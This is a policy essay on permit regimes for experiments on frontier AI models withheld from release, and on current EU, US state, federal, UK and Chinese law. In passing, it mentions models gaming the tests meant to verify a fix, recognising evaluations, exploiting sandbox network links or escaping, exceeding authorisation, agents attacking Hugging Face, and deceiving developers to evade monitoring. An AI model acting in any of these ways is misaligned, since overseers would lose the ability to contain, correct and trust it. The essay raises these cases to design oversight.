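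A backlog of plans awaiting review is the main way a permit could slow safety research. Hiring enough reviewers to read all 40 plans would remove the backlog, though they would miss about 0.4 flawed plans a month. But applications could double the following year, and a company can start more experiments more easily than an agency can find more reviewers.

In this example, reviewers miss the same number of flaws under the notice system as under the licence, provided the authority reads the riskiest notices first. The notice system's waiting period lets reviewers find a flaw before the work starts. Under the licence, they find flaws in low-risk studies only after the work has begun, but 30 mostly harmless studies a month start without a 30-day delay.

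A missed flaw matters more in some experiments than in others. If the company has overlooked an internet connection in its logging service, this might help a thief who is already trying to get in during the study of activations, whereas in a hacking exercise the model itself could find the connection and use it. The licence therefore saves time on experiments where mistakes are likely to do less harm, and keeps individual review for the others.

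However, it relies on the company to classify its experiments honestly. Six weeks into the study, for example, the researchers might find that the model's false reports appear only after hours of difficult work, and want to record its activations while it writes and runs code. This is a sensible next step, but the standing permission wouldn't cover it because the model would be acting. Under all three designs, the team should apply again but could be tempted to call this a small extension. An inspector could catch this by searching the cluster's records for tool use, which the approved study doesn't allow.

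A legislature could combine the designs by giving standing permission for reading a model's activations, setting a waiting period for evaluations in a closed sandbox, and requiring explicit approval for training meant to make a model more capable. This would fit the differences in risk better than applying one rule to "any further experimentation."

A laboratory licence might also entrench the largest companies. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing. A licence that cost $5 million to obtain would hardly affect it, but a university group couldn't pay that to study one model. The government could let such a group work under the licence of the laboratory that holds the model, or provide its own secure computers. Anthropic's size threshold would also exempt small developers, but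 a small company that obtains a very dangerous model shouldn't be exempt.

Large companies can also capture a regulator by becoming its main source of information and of future jobs. Under two tests in Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an intervention should not create an apparatus people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies, and should not systematically disadvantage cautious laboratories. A permit required only for held-back models could fail the second test, because only companies that admit a danger would have to do the paperwork. Applying the requirement to every model above the compute threshold would largely prevent that.

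### Conditions, appeals and the abuse of power

The permit for the study should list the model's hash, the approved machines, the people with access, and the events that would require the work to stop. It should expire after three months, or sooner if the weights change. To renew it, the company should have to report what it learned and what went wrong, including near misses.

Officials need the power to stop an experiment at once, without a hearing that might take weeks, because a model could escape within minutes. But a government could use that power against a company it dislikes, or threaten to use it to win a concession on something else. In June, Amodei proposed limiting the blocking power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse), with protection against political favouritism. In November, he asked for a well-defined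 administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

One workable process would let an official halt an experiment for 14 days. To extend the halt, the authority would have to give written reasons to a panel of technical experts who had no part in the original decision. The company could then appeal to a court. The experiment would stay stopped in the meantime, because a mistaken restart may do much more harm than the delay from a mistaken halt. The authority should publish its reasons within a few months, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

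The government could also abuse the requirement by using the held-back model itself. An intelligence agency might want a system that can break into well-defended networks, and the permit authority would know which companies had one. The law could bar the authority from giving other agencies the weights or access to the model, but a later government could change that law. If the weights stayed at the company and reviewers worked there, officials would at least not have a copy.

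### How a restriction could end

A permit allows one experiment and leaves the model's classification unchanged. To deploy the model, the company would have to show that one of the reasons for holding it back no longer applies. Better tests might show that the model can't do what testers feared, or new safeguards might block the dangerous use. Circumstances outside the company might also have changed, for instance if software owners have fixed the flaws the model could exploit.

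If the company uses a set of tests to guide retraining meant to fix a fault, the model may learn to pass those tests without losing the fault. The authority should therefore keep a separate set that the company never sees and run it only on the finished version. Even these tests may become less reliable, which could make the most capable models the hardest to clear. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

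The authority could lift the restriction in steps. It might first allow 50 vetted customers to use the model in this example for 60 days, with all their use logged, then admit more if nothing serious happened. The company should keep the weights on its own machines throughout, so that it can withdraw access. Publishing the weights would be irreversible, so it should need a separate decision.

The permit system also needs a way to end if it turns out to be unnecessary. Ball signed a 2026 open letter calling for pacing frontier development. He wants the slowdown to be temporary and to leave progress "much faster than even today's rate", as quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Someone who shares that view could support a permit law that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it. The legislature would have to review whether the permits had prevented anything before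 renewing it, but companies could postpone their riskiest work until the law expired.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Anthropic's June framework, Pachocki's post of 22 November and Amodei's essay of 30 November describe limits on frontier AI that apply at different stages of a model's lifecycle.

| Proposal | Main restriction | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The government may block or deter deployment | The model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | The government, drawing on outside assessments |
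| Amodei, November 2026 | The government may block training, internal use and release; new models must wait before improving their successors | The risk to the public is unacceptable; the wait covers significantly more capable models | The government; a qualified agency could extend the wait |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Developers stop at common limits | Models reach an agreed level, measured partly by how well they predict text | Developers, by agreement |

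The framework Anthropic proposed in June focused the government's power on deployment. Anthropic also wanted penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue, increasing with repeated violations. Amodei compared the system to aviation, where a regulator can keep an unsafe design out of service, and thought officials should be able to reverse a release as well as block it. If a company kept a dangerous model for its own engineers, the framework's security rules would apply, but the government's power to block might not, because the company would not be releasing anything.

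By November, Amodei had extended the proposed blocking power to internal use. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. He also proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Unlike an ordinary waiting period for permits, this one would have to run in full even if officials had no objection.

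The hypothetical study would probably not be covered by any of these rules. It isn't deployment, recording activations is hard to describe as internal use for real work, and the study isn't meant to make future models more capable. As described, Amodei's proposal would restrict many of the most dangerous things a company could do with a held-back model, but it would not require a permit for every experiment. That may be a sensible limit, but its weakness is that a company could class work as safety research even when it also improves the company's next model.

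Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a way to measure when developers should stop. Perplexity is low when a model predicts text well. To calculate its logarithm, a program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each correct token and averages over *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*.

If OpenAI's figures follow this formula, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 means the model gave the correct token an average probability of 37% (a geometric mean). At 0.8 this rises to 45%, and at 0.69 to 50%. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to a first limit and pass it only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor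 to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

A perplexity limit would be useful as a trigger because a developer can measure perplexity during training, before it knows what the model can do. However, Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Companies use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Written reasoning also makes models much more capable without lowering perplexity, so a model could stay above the limit and still become dangerous through later training. Measuring perplexity also wouldn't have helped detect GPT-6.1 Astra's problem, which was that it exceeded its authorisation.

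PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki's proposal sets no initial limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that he also doesn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. He does call for developers to have testers attack their safety cases before first use, which comes closer to a permit for internal work. But without an outside authority, each company would decide whether its own safety case had withstood the testing.

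Estimates also differ on how much Amodei's waiting period would delay AI progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

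These estimates depend on the same disputed forecasts, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. He also generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Even so, both analyses suggest the wait would gain months at most, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research, partly because he doesn't think safety cases are a good basis for pacing yet. Some politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

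### Rivals and companies that move abroad

A company could respond to a permit law by moving its withheld model to another country, much as Martin Cline took his gene experiment abroad in 1980. An American law could make this harder by applying to the company wherever it runs the model and by requiring permission before anyone moves the weights overseas. It couldn't stop researchers from leaving and building a new model elsewhere, but they would need many advanced chips, which are easier to control than people.

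Foreign rivals are a more serious difficulty, because they don't have to move to avoid the requirement. If American companies wait for permits while Chinese companies don't, the American lead could shrink. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn partly from published ideas and the answers of released models, so they have less to learn from if American models come out more slowly.

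ChinaTalk concludes that delaying releases would probably preserve the lead and might even widen it. Limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. The effect of requiring a permit for held-back models would fall between these. Delaying a study of activations by a month would have little effect on competition, but banning the use of the strongest internal model for research would have more, because that model may provide most of the company's advantage. These are estimates about a fast-moving race, and a theft of model weights could quickly invalidate them.

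### Where the theory supports approval and where it doesn't

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies drug regulation, examined the comparison with the FDA in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a draft he marked as preliminary. He defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a veto. The regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. A rule that only requires a form and a fee before a sale doesn't count.

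The drug approval system gives companies a reason to test more, because the regulator wants more evidence than they do. It also encourages them to behave well over many years, since they need the regulator's approval for future products. Both effects could apply to AI companies, which release models far more often than drug companies release drugs.

Carpenter thinks simply copying the FDA would work badly for frontier AI. A drug regulator knows which molecule it is judging, which company makes it, and roughly what could go wrong. It can check for harms such as liver damage with well-established tests and statistics. An AI model is harder to define as a product, its developers may be hard to observe, and its risks may spread from one system to others. Some harms may also be so unfamiliar that nobody can list them or estimate their probabilities. Carpenter warns of the Lucretius problem, the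 mistake of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

Permits for individual experiments avoid some of this uncertainty. A hash identifies the exact model, and the application identifies the machines and the team. Few things could go wrong when researchers study a model's activations, but the uncertainty returns once the model can act. The FDA's system also uses experiments to find out whether a drug is safe, whereas for a model withheld from deployment, the experiment may be the main source of danger.

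Bronwyn Howell makes a related criticism in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that tends to favour markets. Howell argues that the usual methods of managing risk work poorly when nobody knows the possible outcomes. An approval might then give false reassurance, because the reviewers have only checked for the dangers they thought of. This is a strong objection to any permit that certifies a model as safe, but a weaker one to limits on time, access and network connections, which can reduce harms that nobody predicted.

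In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles studied the choice between releasing an algorithm and testing it first, assuming substantial uncertainty about the harm it might do to people other than its developer and users. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing alone produces the best result for society. When tests are cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability for harm comes close, even if the developer can't pay for all the damage it might cause.

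Liability matters because a developer that doesn't pay for harm has too little reason to choose a safer design, and an approval authority reviews only the designs that companies bring to it. Amodei also wants to keep liability, and thinks complying with an AI law should not protect a company from paying for harm caused by its carelessness. No company could pay enough for a catastrophe, so preventing one has to rely more on testing.

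Whether a small trial is worthwhile depends partly on the chance of harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an algorithm would bring benefits worth 10 and has a 20% chance of causing harm worth 100. Releasing it at once has an expected value of 10 − 20, or −10. Suppose a trial at 5% of full scale costs 1 and reveals whether the algorithm is harmful. If harm and benefits are proportional to scale, the trial itself has an expected value of 0.05 × (−10) − 1, or −1.5. The later release, which happens only if the algorithm proves harmless, adds 0.8 × 0.95 × 10, or 7.6. Testing first is therefore worth 6.1. If the chance of harm were only 1%, immediate release would be slightly better, at 9 against about 8.9.

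If even the small trial could cause the full harm, because the model might escape, the value of testing falls to 0.5 − 20 − 1 + 7.6, or −12.9. That is worse than releasing the algorithm and much worse than leaving it in storage. Containment that prevented 99% of the harm during the trial would raise the value to 6.9. The case for experimenting on a dangerous model therefore depends mostly on containment, so reviewers should focus mainly on that.

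Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) provide some support for limiting the pace. In their model, people learn about a technology partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting, and the regulator doesn't know how this learning works. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the technology can grow that responds to new information, gives the best worst-case guarantee. It is also the only such rule that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would still want to follow it later.

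A waiting period between models and a permit that lets a team increase a model's access in steps are both crude speed limits. Deciding on each experiment separately doesn't limit the overall pace, since an authority could approve a hundred at once. The theory fits best when danger grows with scale. But a single experiment that lets a model escape could suddenly extend the technology's reach, and a speed limit wouldn't help after that.

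### Constitutional limits in the United States

Companies would probably challenge an American permit law in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) groups the likely challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, and concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers draft it with these challenges in mind.

The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an official ban on speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge did temporarily bar a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

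An approval requirement is harder to impose on software because code may count as protected expression. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A company might argue that model weights are expression too. The government would reply that running a dangerous model is conduct, like growing a pathogen. That reply is strongest for experiments in which the model attacks something, and weakest if officials try to stop researchers from publishing what they learned.

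If a court treated the permit as a licence to speak, the design of the requirement could decide the case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films, holding that the censor must prove the case for a ban, decide quickly, and get a prompt ruling from a court. A permit that puts the burden of proof on the applicant and forbids the work until the authority answers would fail that test. A notice system with a fixed deadline would have a better chance. A legislature would be safest regulating access to the weights and machines and leaving publication alone, apart from narrow rules on details that would help someone build a weapon.

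Administrative law limits what an agency can do with vague instructions from Congress. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has needed clear authority for decisions of major economic or political importance. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. An agency that tried to regulate held-back models under a general power over commerce or product safety could easily lose in court. A new law should therefore explicitly name internal experiments, the thresholds, and the grounds for refusal. The agency would still have to explain each decision well enough for a court to see that it was reasonable.

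The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give people fair procedures and to treat them equally, and the Fifth Amendment places similar duties on the federal government. A law that punished a company for failing to use "significant caution" might be too vague, since the company couldn't know in advance what was illegal. Written permit conditions would solve much of this problem. The government would also have to give the company notice and a hearing, though in an emergency it can usually act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

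States have a further problem because companies train one model for the whole country. According to an article in Lawfare, a state that regulates training interferes with commerce in other states, and the Constitution restricts such interference. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian rule that affected pig farmers in other states, but the article distinguishes that case from AI. A state permit for experiments inside the state's data centres would be easier to defend than a rule about how companies train models everywhere.

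A federal law would avoid that dispute, but the president, who opposes binding rules on AI, could veto it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if all of them voted for a permit law, an override would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

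## What current law requires

In most places, a company that holds back a model can decide for itself what to do with it. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and US federal AI law do not require a developer to get official permission before experimenting on such a model. China may be a partial exception, because some high-risk research there needs an ethics committee's approval. Existing laws mostly require developers to assess risks, secure their models and report serious incidents, but only some of these duties apply to a model that no customer uses.

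| Jurisdiction | Does the law reach a model that is never released? | Must anyone approve an experiment first? | Can an authority stop one? | Must developers report internal use or incidents? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Lawyers disagree about models used only internally | No | Not directly, though the Commission can order a developer to reduce risks | Serious incidents, if the law covers the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
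| California | Yes | No | No | Both | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Probably, since the amended law follows California's | No | No specific power | Incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal | No general AI law | No | No specific power | Only voluntarily | None |
| UK | No specific law | No | No specific power | Only voluntarily | None specific to AI |
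| China | Rules on public AI services don't, but research ethics rules may | Possibly, by an ethics committee | The committee can suspend work it approved | Institutions register listed high-risk research | Varies by law |

### The EU's exclusions for research

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, although many of its duties began later. It has separate rules for AI systems, such as a coding assistant with its tools and permissions, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The strictest duties on models apply to those with systemic risk, which roughly means models that match the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate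 it, reduce its risks, protect it from cyberattack and report serious incidents.

A developer plans its computing in advance, so it often knows before training begins that a model will pass the threshold. Once it knows, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission won't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. The duty to notify is close to the trigger that a permit law would need, because it applies without anyone first having to find the model dangerous.

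The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems built and used only for scientific research and development. If nobody has used a held-back model for real work, a study of its activations or a hacking test in a sandbox would probably fall outside the Act.

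Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase refers to planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it poorly describes a test that was meant to stay in a sandbox.

These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the first long stage of training. The Commission expects the developer to assess risks continuously from then on. The duties, including the early risk assessments, clearly apply if the model eventually goes on sale, but it is unclear whether they applied at all if the developer trains the model and then decides never to sell it.

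### The dispute over internal use

It is also unclear whether the EU AI Act applies when a company lets its staff use a model for real work but never releases it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), an unreviewed memo for Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal use.

The argument against this starts from Article 2. It applies the Act to anyone who places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, but for a general-purpose model it mentions only placing it on the market. A company whose engineers use an unreleased model has arguably put something into service, but it hasn't offered anything for sale.

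Pistillo answers that engineers rarely use a bare model. To write and run code, a model needs software around it, access to files and permission to act, and the model together with these is a system. Under the EU AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. By this reasoning, the Act covers the model inside an internal coding assistant.

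The recital also exempts models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its answers titled *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission read this to mean that the exemption doesn't cover them. Its 2025 guidelines are less clear. They give internal use as an example of placing a model on the market, but only where the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

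The weak point in Pistillo's argument is its heavy reliance on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't override them. Pistillo relies on this rule when he rejects a reading of another recital that would widen the research exclusion. A company could use the same rule against him, because Article 3 defines the market in terms of supplying a model commercially. The guidelines don't settle the matter, since they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

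Even if Pistillo is right, the Act applies only if the system has some connection to the EU. A held-back model used only by a company's staff in San Francisco might have none. If the company's engineers in Dublin used the model, or used code the model had written in California, the Act would arguably apply.

A company might also try to call its internal use of a model scientific research. Pistillo separates scientific research from product research by borrowing a distinction from the EU's law on chemicals. That law treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production in a pilot plant counts as product research. By analogy, researchers who deliberately train a small deceptive model to study deception are doing science, and engineers who use a model to improve the company's training methods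 are developing a product. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at the CERN particle accelerator, and a scientific finding may later improve a product.

This exclusion would rarely cover a model held back from release, because most such models were meant for customers and so weren't built solely for science. Even researchers who only record activations would have to rely on Article 2(8), which may no longer apply once other staff have started using the model in their work.

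The Commission could regulate some withheld models without winning this argument. Its guidelines treat everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model. If GPT-6.1 Astra shares a pre-training run with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra in the EU, the Commission could treat the withheld version as a later stage of a model already on the market. The same would apply if OpenAI reuses the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, as it hopes to, and sells the result in the EU.

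### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may use other methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

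That chapter contains the closest thing in EU rules to a condition on experiments. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise to assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, and to proceed with developing or using the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They also recognise that they will often have to match the state of the art in safety measures. They are expected to have outside evaluators test most new models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they can't find anyone qualified. They must also report to the Commission's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But the developer decides what risk is acceptable, and it can start an experiment without waiting for the AI Office to respond.

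The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall has no effect if no customer has the model.

The Commission has another power that might apply to an internal experiment. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It could presumably require better containment before the work continued. This process would take far too long to stop a model that was escaping, and the developer could first contest whether the Act covered internal use of the model.

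### California's reports on internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, covers unreleased models much more clearly. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and the count includes computing used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

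The law mainly covers catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The risk may arise from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A held-back model on an offline drive could therefore pose such a risk, because somebody might steal it.

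Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks. It must cover the security of unreleased model weights, the risks of internal use, and how the developer reviews those risks before using a model extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use.

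The public can't read these summaries, and officials may not learn much from them, because a company that does little assessment won't have much to summarise. The law doesn't require officials to respond to a summary, and it doesn't give them the power to stop what the summary describes.

SB 53 makes companies' voluntary promises more enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. However, the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a tiny amount for a company of Anthropic's size.

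Giving an outside evaluator access to a model doesn't count as deployment under SB 53. A developer can therefore have experts test a held-back model without publishing the report the law requires when it releases a new model. This avoids discouraging outside tests, but the public may never learn that the model exists.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have restricted internal use directly. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could have used it only for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Much like the 2023 proposal, this would have let a company test a dangerous model but not use it to make its engineers more productive. Before training began, the developer would also have needed a way to shut down every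 copy under its control. The bill did not include permits for experiments. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, private organisations designated by the state would certify AI models, and developers of certified models would get some protection from lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so a company would have had little reason to seek it for a model it never meant to release.

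### New York and other states

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a stricter rule than California's SB 53, barring large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and follows much of SB 53.

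Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it happened, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the original ban applied only to deployment, so neither version of the law would have required permission for an internal experiment.

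Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, and nobody should assume that the answers for California and New York also hold there.

### Federal measures in the United States

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) discusses reports from spring 2026 that the Trump administration might require official review of new AI models before release. Anthropic had just withheld Mythos Preview, and some officials wanted an approval process similar to the one for new drugs.

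Lyons opposed the idea, partly because Anthropic had found the danger and limited access to the model without any government mandate. He expected companies' concern for their reputations, and lawsuits over actual harm, to encourage similar care in future. His argument is reasonable for Mythos Preview, but it depends on the company finding the danger and admitting it. Victims also can't sue unless they know what happened, and several organisations affected by AI agents in 2026 found out only when the developer told them.

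Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a new model's release, although it includes some national security measures, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. If the government won't require a licence to release a model, it is unlikely to require one for tests inside a company.

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. A signatory that ignored an auditor's warning about a held-back model would face no legal penalty under the accord, though it might lose some public trust.

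Congress is considering several proposals but has passed none. The furthest-reaching is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which was still in committee in late 2026. Tom's Guide reports that it would require companies to get government authorisation to develop advanced models. Nobody could train or modify a covered model until a new department had written safety rules. As The Standard describes it, this pause would also prevent a developer from retraining a held-back model to make it safer.

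Two other drafts are narrower. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic privately gave members of Congress. It would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe. "Use" could include internal use, but developers would not need the government's approval beforehand.

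Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That is hard to reconcile with an essay Amodei wrote later in November. Lotz quotes him as writing that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### The UK and China

The UK has no law specific to frontier models, and its AI Security Institute cannot order a company to stop an experiment. General laws apply, but they deal mostly with harm after it happens. For example, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, but prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. That would be difficult to prove if a company had tried to keep its model in a sandbox and failed.

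China controls releases more tightly. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies offering the public an AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the rules exclude organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a held-back model is not covered by the country's main approval system for chatbots.

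A separate set of trial measures on research ethics, in force since December 2023, might still cover this research. They require an institution's ethics committee to review research with certain ethical risks before it starts. The authorities also arrange a second review by outside experts for work on a high-risk list. The list includes highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could endanger safety or health, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion.

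It's uncertain whether a test of a general-purpose model would count as developing either of these, and the measures were not written to address escaped AI agents. The institution also conducts the first review itself, and it may want the research to go ahead. Still, this is the closest equivalent in the table to the approval that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023, and the committee can suspend or end work it has approved.

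### How a breach would come to light

Most of these laws rely on developers to report their own failures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, summarises the EU Code's rules on serious incidents. Signatories have between 2 and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the incident's severity, and then provide updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Serious disruption of critical infrastructure has to be reported within two days, and a major cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights within five.

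SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But its definition of an incident leaves out some of the worst things that could happen to a withheld model, including the theft of its weights, unless the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model that could design pathogens, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident until somebody was hurt or killed, and by then the authorities would have lost their best chance to prepare.

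Loss of control also counts only if it kills or injures someone. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test of hacking skills, which may not fall under this exclusion, so lawyers could argue about whether the attack was reportable even if the agents deceived OpenAI. A developer that reads the definition narrowly could leave many near misses unreported.

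SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

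SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who sees an internal model hide its actions might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also protects only disclosures to officials or to certain people inside the company, not to the press.

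The November warnings about unreleased models nevertheless reached the public through journalists. After Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Congress could arrange this by inviting them to testify. EU law offers somewhat more protection to people who go public. Its whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can protect them if officials failed to act on an earlier report or if the danger to the public is imminent.

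Auditors could find breaches that nobody reports. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary of its report. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill. The final law requires companies only to describe how they use outside assessors.

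Inspectors would be better able to find an unreported experiment, because they could compare a company's records with what is running on its machines. The Commission can demand access to a model, but SB 53 created no inspectors. The Attorney General could investigate a suspected violation, but would first need a reason to suspect one.

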